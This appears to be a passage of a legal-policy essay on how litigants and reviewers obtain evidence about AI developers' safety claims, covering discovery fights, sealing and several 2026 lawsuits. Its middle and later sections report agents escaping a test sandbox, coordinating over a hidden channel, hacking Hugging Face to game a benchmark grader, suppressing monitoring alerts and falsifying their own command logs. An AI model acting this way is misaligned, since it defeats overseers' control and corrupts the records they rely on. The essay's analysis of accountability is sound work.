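OpenAI argued in court that the earlier analysis had tried to answer a different but closely related question, and that the 78 million conversations were incomplete and unrepresentative. A tool built to estimate how often a model repeats text might be unable to find every article belonging to one newspaper. But knowing about the analysis would have helped the publishers. In a safety dispute, a challenger should ask what the developer has already measured as well as what it can search, since an honest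 answer about what it can search may reveal nothing about what it has measured.

Wang had already ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs and parts of its president's journal, as Bloomberg's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March. In May, OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been available on one of the inspection machines since April 2025. The publishers argue in their brief that OpenAI therefore either didn't know what it had produced or concealed where the conversations were.

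The publishers have asked Wang to sanction OpenAI. They want her to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, substantial copying of their work, bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations, and make it pay some of their costs. A court can sanction a company for disobeying an order without finding that it meant to deprive its opponent of evidence, so an early preservation order may help a challenger later even if the company doesn't comply.

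In its August response, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called the disputed conduct routine in heavily litigated cases. Wang's findings about the witness and the redactions are stronger evidence than the publishers' accusation that OpenAI deliberately misled the court.

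The publishers have faced objections too. In October 2026 they withdrew a study after OpenAI complained that the publishers' lawyers had not disclosed that they funded it. A year earlier, the court had refused to order the Times to hand over records of its use of an AI tool. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025) explains that the request was not relevant to the main copyright questions, and that lawyers would have had to review tens of thousands of entries.

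The public still can't read the most important testimony, because what Monaco said in April about OpenAI's ability to search is redacted in the published version of the brief. *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a sentence that is redacted right after the words "Monaco admitted". As of early November, the publishers were still waiting for Stein to rule on whether he could decide central issues without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

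### Meta's internal messages

Meta had said that it kept the mix of data behind its Llama 2 model secret for competitive reasons. Lawyers for authors who sued the company in 2023, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, later obtained internal messages in which employees discussed downloading books from LibGen, an online library of pirated works, and worried about doing so. They told the court that the messages contradicted sworn testimony. By their account, Mark Zuckerberg had denied any part in the decision to use LibGen, but one message said that the decision followed an "escalation to MZ".

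Meta asked to keep much of this material sealed. In January 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the request was designed to "avoid negative publicity" rather than to protect business secrets. He warned that if Meta made another request that broad, he would unseal everything.

The authors lost their main claim despite the messages. In June 2025, Chhabria ruled for Meta on the use of their books for training, largely because they had offered too little evidence that the training hurt the market for their work. A lawsuit over a model's safety could fail in a similar way, because emails showing that managers ignored a warning might embarrass a developer without proving that its model injured the person suing.

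LibGen was public, so the authors knew what to look for in Meta's files. But a challenger who suspects that a developer ran an unpublished safety test may not know the test's name, or whether it took place.

### Matching the safeguard to the secret

A safety dispute can involve several kinds of secret, and the usual protective order suits only some of them.

| Secret | Possible safeguard | What the challenger gives up |
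|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Access for outside lawyers and vetted experts | Help from her own staff, and the freedom to publish |
| Users' conversations | A sample without personal details | Clues that the redactions remove, and most examples of rare failures |
| Model weights | Query access, or tests on the developer's premises | A view of the model's internal workings, or control over the equipment |
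| Hazardous test content | A neutral expert who reports a summary | The chance to dispute individual questions and answers |
| Classified material | Cleared lawyers, official summaries or a special advocate | Direct knowledge of the evidence against her |

Courts have the most practice with trade secrets, which often lose value as a product ages. The larger difficulty may be finding a qualified expert whom the developer will accept. A challenger from a small research group may be the person who best understands the records, but an "attorneys' eyes only" label would keep her from reading them.

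Removing names may not be enough to keep users' conversations anonymous, since a user's description of an illness or a dispute at work can identify them. But redacting every detail could hide why an answer was dangerous. A neutral expert could review a few unredacted conversations to check whether the redactions had changed the result.

A challenger seldom needs a copy of the model's weights. Query access, which lets her send requests and read the answers, is enough to test many claims about safeguards. It's less useful for testing a claim that a model has no hidden abilities, because the model might behave differently when it detects a test. To test such a claim, an expert might want to study the model's internal activity on the developer's machines.

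The developer could watch the expert's test requests and learn the challenger's strategy. The order could forbid the developer's lawyers and engineers from reading the requests until the expert files her report. It should also name the exact model version and settings, and let the expert confirm that they stay the same throughout the test.

Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain instructions too dangerous to circulate, even among lawyers. A neutral expert could read the model's answers, grade them without knowing which result either side wanted, and report the scores. The challenger would have to trust the expert's judgment. If each side could submit test questions and a grading scheme in advance, the challenger would have some influence over the test without seeing the answers.

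Cen and colleagues argue that courts should ask what access would be enough for the fact in dispute. A developer might offer a representative sample of its data, controlled access to its logs or supervised testing instead of the full records. A substitute is useful only if it can reveal the suspected problem. A summary of average scores, for example, would not show that a developer had repeated a test until it got a good result.

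### Classified evidence

Some AI safety evidence may be classified. For example, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting. A protective order covering a company's secrets cannot authorise anyone to read such results.

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets out how American courts handle classified material in criminal cases. A defendant who wants to use such material has to tell the prosecution in advance, and the judge holds a closed hearing on whether it is relevant. The government may then offer a summary instead, or admit the facts the material would tend to prove. The judge can accept the substitute only if it leaves the defendant substantially as able to defend himself. If no substitute is good enough and the government still refuses to disclose the material, the judge can rule against the government on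 an issue or dismiss charges.

Prosecutors have a reason to offer a fair summary of secret evidence because they could lose the case if they don't. In a private lawsuit against an AI developer, the government might lose nothing by refusing. It could invoke the state secrets privilege, which removes evidence from a civil case altogether, and the challenger might then have to drop her claim. The developer could also be harmed if the missing evidence would have supported its defence.

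British courts sometimes let a special advocate see evidence that is withheld from one party. The advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who represents that party's interests in closed hearings. Parliament created the role for immigration cases in 1997. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended it to civil cases involving national security, but not to those involving only ordinary commercial secrets.

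A special advocate can argue that material should be disclosed and cross-examine the government's witnesses. But after seeing the secret evidence, the advocate generally needs permission to discuss the case with the person they represent. That person may be the only one who knows that a date is wrong or that a witness has a grudge. In a 2009 case about control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, the House of Lords ruled that a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to instruct the advocate effectively.

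This method would suit a dispute over a closed model better if the challenger's knowledge were mostly technical, because she could tell the advocate before the closed hearing how a weapons test should work and which mistakes to look for. The advocate would still need an expert in the room to recognise any mistake she had not listed.

### When secret evidence leaks

A protective order relies on the people who receive the evidence to keep it secret. In the lawsuits over Zyprexa, Eli Lilly's drug for schizophrenia, patients accused the company of playing down the risks of weight gain and diabetes. David Egilman, a doctor working as an expert for the plaintiffs' lawyers, had access to Lilly's internal documents under a protective order. In December 2006 he sent some of them to James Gottstein, a lawyer in Alaska who had subpoenaed them in an unrelated case. Gottstein passed them to a New York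 Times reporter and others, and the newspaper put the story on its front page.

The order required Egilman to give Lilly a reasonable chance to object to a subpoena. He told the company about the subpoena but began sending documents before the date stated in it. Judge Jack Weinstein found that Egilman, Gottstein and the reporter had conspired to get around the order. He ordered Gottstein and others to return the documents but refused to bar several websites from publishing them, because copies were already spreading online. Egilman later paid Lilly $100,000 to settle.

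The public arguably had a strong interest in the documents' contents. In 2009, Lilly pleaded guilty to illegally promoting Zyprexa for unapproved uses and agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle criminal and civil cases. But companies can cite the leak when they ask for stricter terms, which makes access harder for later challengers. Their argument would be stronger for model weights than for old marketing plans, because anyone with enough computing power could run leaked weights without the developer's safeguards, and no court could undo the leak.

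### When evidence of danger stays sealed

Secrecy can also leave the public at risk when it works as the parties intended. West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, in 2001 and obtained internal records about how the company had marketed the drug. The parties settled for $10 million in 2004, and the records stayed sealed. In 2007, an affiliated company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the drug's risk of addiction. Nobody knows how many people would have avoided the drug if the records had become public in 2004.

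Reuters reported in 2019 that judges had sealed evidence about public health or safety in roughly half of the 115 largest groups of product-defect cases in federal courts over the previous 20 years, usually without giving a reason. Both parties may prefer secrecy, since the company avoids publicity and the plaintiff may get a larger settlement. If they both do, no one in the courtroom has a reason to argue for the public.

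Sealing also makes later challengers repeat earlier plaintiffs' work. *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL* (Weld, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a court ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs testimony from three executives in Elon Musk's separate lawsuit. Those plaintiffs knew the testimony existed, but a person injured by an AI model might never learn that an earlier plaintiff had found the same flaw and settled.

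Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids courts to issue orders that conceal a public hazard. In 2016 the US car safety regulator, NHTSA, recommended that protective orders and settlements allow the parties to share safety information with the agency. An order in an AI case could likewise let an expert report a dangerous flaw to a named agency without telling the public how to exploit it.

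## Lawsuits against frontier developers over safety

The copyright plaintiffs wanted OpenAI's logs to prove copying, and anything they learned about the model's behaviour was incidental. Several newer lawsuits concern safety more directly. By early December 2026, only one of the lawsuits below had reached a verdict, and the jury based its decision on a filing deadline. The others began in September or later, so most of the public information about them consists of allegations.

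| Case | Filed | Stage | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | 2024 | Verdict for OpenAI in May 2026 | To undo OpenAI's change into a profit-making company |
| *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* | September 1, 2026 | Government refused key documents after an agreement | Records of the federal framework for reviewing models before release |
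| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology against OpenAI | September 29, 2026 | No known ruling | An order against unauthorised access to computers |
| Four nonprofits against five developers | November 12, 2026 | No known ruling | A freeze on developing the most advanced models |
| California against OpenAI | November 16, 2026 | No known ruling | Changes to OpenAI's practices, penalties and surrendered profits |

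### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it much of its early money. He sued the company and its leaders in 2024, arguing that they had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Safety was relevant only because OpenAI's founders had promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and Musk's lawyers wanted to show that profit had replaced that aim. None of his claims required anyone to decide whether OpenAI's models were safe.

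This was enough to bring some of OpenAI's internal safety practices into evidence. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition about the Deployment Safety Board, a group that reviews models before release. She said Sam Altman, the chief executive, had falsely told her that the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the safety board. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on preparing for more advanced AI, described how Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had reviewed it.

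Both accounts bear on the compliance claim that OpenAI reviewed its models as it had promised. Newspapers had already reported the Indian release in 2024, but the trial added a named witness under oath whom OpenAI's lawyers could question. Campbell agreed under cross-examination that, as far as she could tell, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Her answer may have damaged Musk's standing with the jury, but it did not contradict her testimony about India.

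Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the trial was not about the dangers of AI. This most affected Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, whom Musk had hired as an expert at $5,000 an hour. OpenAI objected to Russell's planned testimony on catastrophic risk, and the judge narrowed it. He could still explain in general terms how AI might help hackers or pursue goals its developers did not intend, and why companies racing each other might neglect safety. OpenAI's lawyers then established that he had not evaluated the company's safety policies.

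Even a better-prepared expert would have needed access to OpenAI's test records, and a claim that made them relevant, to avoid that last problem. An authority on AI risk can tell a jury what might go wrong with models in general, but not whether one company's evaluations were sound. Cost is another obstacle, since a hundred hours at Russell's rate would come to $500,000, which few outside challengers could pay.

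On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on timing, neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had bypassed its own safety reviews. The testimony remains usable, and someone suing over safety could ask for the executives' depositions, as the copyright plaintiffs did.

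### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, in a sandbox meant to be isolated from the internet, without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI said they had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

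About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack, according to the court filing summarised in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The agents tried to obtain data that would raise their test scores. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models or datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

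OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. On August 26 it published a report acknowledging that its models had bypassed the isolation controls and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. METR also examined the break-in, with OpenAI's cooperation. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), but OpenAI could hardly have investigated and written its report in two days. A joint letter from several states earlier that month may have put some pressure on the company.

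The basic facts came out before anyone had sued. They came from Hugging Face (the victim), OpenAI and a reviewer to whom OpenAI had given access. Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate and could examine its own servers, so outsiders could check part of OpenAI's account. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, nobody outside the company would have had comparable records.

### California's case against OpenAI

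California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September. At the end of that month, his office announced that it had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company in San Francisco. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community.

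The suit comes closer than any of the others to testing a published safety claim. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta identifies several assurances that he considers misleading:

- OpenAI monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in secure environments that they could not break out of.
- It ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight.

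He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

OpenAI conceded in its August report that the isolation failed in July. The remaining dispute is whether the assurances were misleading when OpenAI gave them, since a company can honestly believe that a sandbox is secure and be wrong. One incident that came to light after July was a May attack on RubyGems, a library of shared code. If OpenAI's staff saw alerts about the attack at the time, their June statements about secure testing would be hard to defend. If nobody noticed, the isolation claim might have been sincere, but the monitoring claim would look worse. The alert logs and staff messages from May and June could show whether anyone noticed.

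Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that the statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone relied on them or that OpenAI meant to deceive. OpenAI can argue that words such as "robust" are too vague to be false, since American courts often treat general praise of a product as sales talk. A promise of constant oversight is easier to check, because records would show how many test runs a person or automated system was monitoring. Developers who want to limit their legal risk may decide to make fewer promises of that sort in their next system card.

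### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta alleges that during the state's investigation, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If those 27 are among the more than 80, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them.

The figure is stronger evidence than the accusations around it because it reportedly came from OpenAI, and American courts generally let a party's own statements be used against it. But it became public through the state's complaint, which does not give OpenAI's wording. A loss of control might mean an attack on another company, or an agent that opened a forbidden web page and stopped. OpenAI might also have counted only the more serious cases in its public total. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026)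 mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents across the industry. Different definitions probably explain much of the difference between 27, 80 and tens of thousands, so OpenAI's instructions for classifying incidents would be among the first documents worth requesting.

Calculating a rate would also require the total number of test runs. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 0.8% in 10,000 runs, but 0.0008% in ten million. The controls would look far more reliable at the lower rate, though neither rate would excuse a serious attack.

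The count is also limited by what OpenAI detected. According to Boone, the company disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that does this may leave no record of what it did next. Even if discovery gave the state everything in OpenAI's files, the total could therefore be too low. Records held by other companies, like Hugging Face's server logs, might reveal some of the missing incidents.

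### What the subpoenas produced

Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. He says it answered his office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. His account suggests that OpenAI produced few internal records.

OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

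Fewer than seven weeks passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit. Large companies often spend that long negotiating what a subpoena covers, so a limited response by mid-November could mean delay, refusal or both. Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena. By suing, he gained access to ordinary discovery, including depositions of the engineers who ran the tests, but he also gave OpenAI the right to question the state's evidence and witnesses.

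OpenAI's point about other labs may be a weak defence even if it is true. Bonta's claim concerns what OpenAI told the public, and another company's failures would not make those statements accurate. Those failures could matter to the remedy, because a judge deciding what safeguards to order would want to know what is feasible.

The nuisance claim gives the state another reason to ask for internal records. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court held manufacturers responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. Emails, risk assessments and earlier incident reports would show what it knew. The argument stretches the lead paint case, which concerned a product already in people's houses. OpenAI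 could argue that there is nothing to clean up because the break-in has ended, and Bonta would answer that the testing continues.

The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting misleading statements instead could make the total much larger. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, courts counted hundreds of thousands of misleading brochures and other communications, and the penalty came to about $302 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order to change its practices could cost the company more than the penalties or the forfeited profits.

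### Standing without an injury of one's own

A state attorney general can bring such a case without having suffered any harm. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group based in New York, needed a different basis for suing. On September 29, seven weeks before California sued, LASST sued OpenAI over the break-in. It is not asking for damages. Constantin cites a CNBC report that LASST's suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

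LASST also sues under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. The spending must serve a mission the organisation already had, and the cost of preparing the lawsuit does not count. OpenAI could argue that LASST, a group of lawyers who work on AI safety, did little in response to the hack except prepare to sue. LASST's timesheets may therefore be examined before OpenAI's test logs.

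This argument would probably have been harder to make in federal court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to an abortion drug by medical groups that claimed to have spent resources opposing it, and held that such spending does not give an organisation standing. A state court that accepts diverted resources as a basis for standing may be the only realistic option for a research group that wants to challenge a safety claim.

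On the merits, LASST relies on California's anti-hacking statute, which covers people who knowingly access a computer without permission or cause someone else to do so. The group alleges both that the agents knew what they were doing and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". A recent state law, AB 316, bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. LASST must still prove the other parts of its case, including that somebody at OpenAI had the required knowledge.

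If the case survives, that question of knowledge could give LASST access to the same files California wants, including those about the decision to run the tests without classifiers. LASST could request them early, because California's rules let a plaintiff serve document requests ten days after serving the complaint, even if the judge hasn't yet decided whether the claim is legally sound. A judge can pause discovery in the meantime, however. There is no public sign yet that OpenAI has produced anything. LASST based its complaint largely on OpenAI's published account of the break-in and on news reports. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

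LASST could subpoena server logs from Hugging Face, which is not a party to the case. OpenAI had no opportunity to edit or delete these logs, which would serve the same purpose as the crashed Tesla's onboard computer in *Benavides*.

The injunction LASST wants would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access, and from unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. Tyler Whitmer, the group's founder, told Lotz he hopes it would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. The order would mostly repeat existing law and would not specify a safer way to test. It would be useful after another break-in, when a judge could demand an explanation without a new lawsuit, though the parties would again argue about whether OpenAI had acted knowingly.

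### The suit to freeze frontier development

Whitmer is also one of the lawyers in a much broader case. On November 12, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, all nonprofits, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco (Nagle, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, 2026). Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack, then covers other incidents, including an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report by an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police.

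According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Another is the development of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would exceed them. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing the most advanced models. As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

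The plaintiffs rely mainly on the defendants' own executives, quoting at length their public warnings about catastrophic harm. Because these warnings are already public, the plaintiffs avoid the usual problem of getting evidence. This approach does less to test safety claims, because an executive's statement that AI could be catastrophic is not evidence that a particular safeguard failed. It could also discourage future disclosures, since a developer that reports incidents and admits uncertainty in its system cards gives opponents more to quote than one that keeps quiet.

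Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that some lawyers doubt whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster. The plaintiffs can point to past incidents, but those caused limited damage, and the plaintiffs seek a remedy for a much larger danger that remains a prediction. The four groups, like LASST, also have to show that they lost money or property. And a judge may feel that the decision to halt an industry belongs to Congress or the state legislature.

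This is the only case here that could allow a comparison between developers. OpenAI says every major lab has the same problem, but testing that claim requires incident records from several companies, classified under the same definition. A judge could order each defendant to produce its incident count in a common format. Because the defendants compete with one another, they would ask to have the records labeled "attorneys' eyes only", which could keep the comparison from the public.

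### Asking the government for the records

The federal government may also hold evidence about closed models. In August 2026 the White House introduced a framework for reviewing such models before release. It called the framework voluntary and described it only in general terms. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework itself, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group sued four federal bodies on September 1 to enforce the request.

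The suit relies on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets any person request a federal agency's records. The requester doesn't need to have been injured or to have a claim against a developer, so the suit avoids the standing problem that LASST faces. Protect Democracy also asked for a preliminary injunction to get the documents quickly, with supporting statements from several people, including a California state senator.

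The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, still declined to produce key documents. It withheld 30 records in full. A judge can require an agency to list what it has withheld, justify each refusal and submit the records for the judge to read in private. Requesters rarely get depositions in such cases, so they depend heavily on the agency's description of documents they have not seen.

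Winning would give the public only part of what a challenger needs, because the request concerns the rules of the review, not the results for any model. The rules might still reveal whether the government tests models itself or mostly reads the developers' reports. A request for the results would face the exemption for confidential business information. In 2019 the US Supreme Court read that exemption broadly to protect information a company normally keeps private, at least when the government has promised secrecy. Test records a developer hands over voluntarily may therefore be as hard to obtain from the government as from the developer.

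### Deaths, and safety testing that may have been rushed

Families have brought separate lawsuits over suicides and violence that they blame on chatbots. These plaintiffs were clearly injured, so they should reach discovery more easily. Most of these cases concern what a chatbot said to one person, but some also concern testing. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died in 2025, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to release the model before a Google product.

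The Washington Post had already reported in 2024, based on employees' accounts, that testers had about a week, so that allegation did not come from discovery. Discovery of test schedules and messages between the safety team and managers could confirm or refute it, and could show whether anyone tested how the model responds in long conversations with a suicidal teenager. The Raines would still have to connect rushed testing to their son's death, which OpenAI denies causing.

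Discovery can be painful for the plaintiffs who seek it. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had requested a list of people who attended Adam Raine's memorial. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's death, and her case survived the defendants' motion to dismiss. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and other families, so no jury heard evidence about how the product had been tested.

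States have more money than private plaintiffs and less reason to settle quietly. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over alleged misrepresentations about ChatGPT. He also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026). In September he asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Boone counts at least eight states with cases over ChatGPT, and 42 attorneys general have served OpenAI with a subpoena that covers its safety policies. If one attorney general obtains the alleged warnings, the others will know which documents to request.

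### What unfinished cases can show

Courts will soon rule in some of these cases, and the early rulings will be easy to misread. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. A decision to let California's case continue would therefore not be a finding that OpenAI misled anyone. If LASST's case were dismissed for lack of standing, that would not mean the court had found OpenAI's sandbox adequate. Even a preliminary injunction would rest on a judgment about who is likely to win, made before most of the evidence is in.

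The material already public also varies in reliability. OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the break-in, so it is not in doubt. The admission of more than 80 losses of control is probably accurate as a minimum, but its meaning is unclear until someone publishes the list. Murati and Campbell gave sworn testimony, which deserves more weight than an allegation, but no court decided whether to believe it. The claims that OpenAI ignored warnings before July and stonewalled investigators are one side's allegations.

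The lack of internal documents so far does not show that none exist or that litigation cannot reach them. If California had to wait as long as the copyright plaintiffs did for a usable sample, it would get its logs in the second half of 2028, by which time OpenAI will have retired every model it was testing in July 2026. The logs could still prove what the company knew when it gave its assurances, but they would provide little evidence about whether its newest models were under control.

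Many state cases against companies end before a verdict, in a settlement that a judge turns into a binding order. The company usually admits nothing, but it may have to report future incidents or let an independent monitor inspect its records. Regular inspections might be more useful than a verdict about a past event to someone who mainly wants to know whether the company's safety controls work.

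## Outside reviews by consent or by statute

Some outsiders have seen a developer's internal records without suing, because the developer agreed or a law required it. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, and eight days later it let outside researchers start reading the agents' transcripts. To get access that quickly, the researchers accepted OpenAI's limits on what they could investigate and publish.

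### METR's inquiry into the break-in

METR conducted this inquiry under an agreement it reached with OpenAI on July 29, without an order from a court or regulator. It had already called publicly for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the companies' own investigations, as The Decoder reported. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

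The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13. The researchers could not investigate earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, or how the company handled its own investigation. These exclusions cover much of what California needs to prove, because Attorney General Bonta's case depends partly on what OpenAI's staff knew before July and what they did about it.

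Within those limits, the researchers had deep access. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on a hidden message board. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, who were not under oath.

To check whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to match each one to an agent in the transcripts they had. On the second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts, 15 of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and its own larger check suggested that they covered roughly 30% of the activity. METR wrote in its draft that it might be missing important events. OpenAI then invited the researchers back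 and supplied about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simpler rule, some of which they already had. This time they could match 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set.

METR had no power to demand the missing transcripts, but it could have published a report stating that the evidence was incomplete. That possibility probably gave OpenAI a reason to provide the transcripts. A challenger with two overlapping sets of records could use the same test in a lawsuit.

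The inquiry also changed the public account of the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers themselves. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

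Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own commands. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. A court or anyone else relying on such logs as evidence would need to rule out tampering by the model as well as by the company.

The researchers could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model. The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's servers and had to ask for each set of data. They also had to accept OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, and that they had missed no critical steps between June 26 and July 6, when OpenAI erased an earlier message board.

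Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and its summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

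OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the review's scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and OpenAI allowed it to publish 30. After several rounds of comments and redactions, METR published its report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI. METR stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One of the noted gaps concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which would matter to anyone asking why the model misbehaved.

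OpenAI mentions in its technical report that METR's assessment informed its analysis. METR had not seen the report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking the report's claims, so the mention is not an endorsement, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

METR also acknowledges in a footnote that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected some of its judgment calls about drafting, editing and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Few reviewers admit to such pressure so openly. The footnote doesn't list the affected passages, so readers cannot tell how much the worry mattered.

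### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has given METR the narrower job of judging an argument the company has already written. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public would not. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment that the risk was very low.

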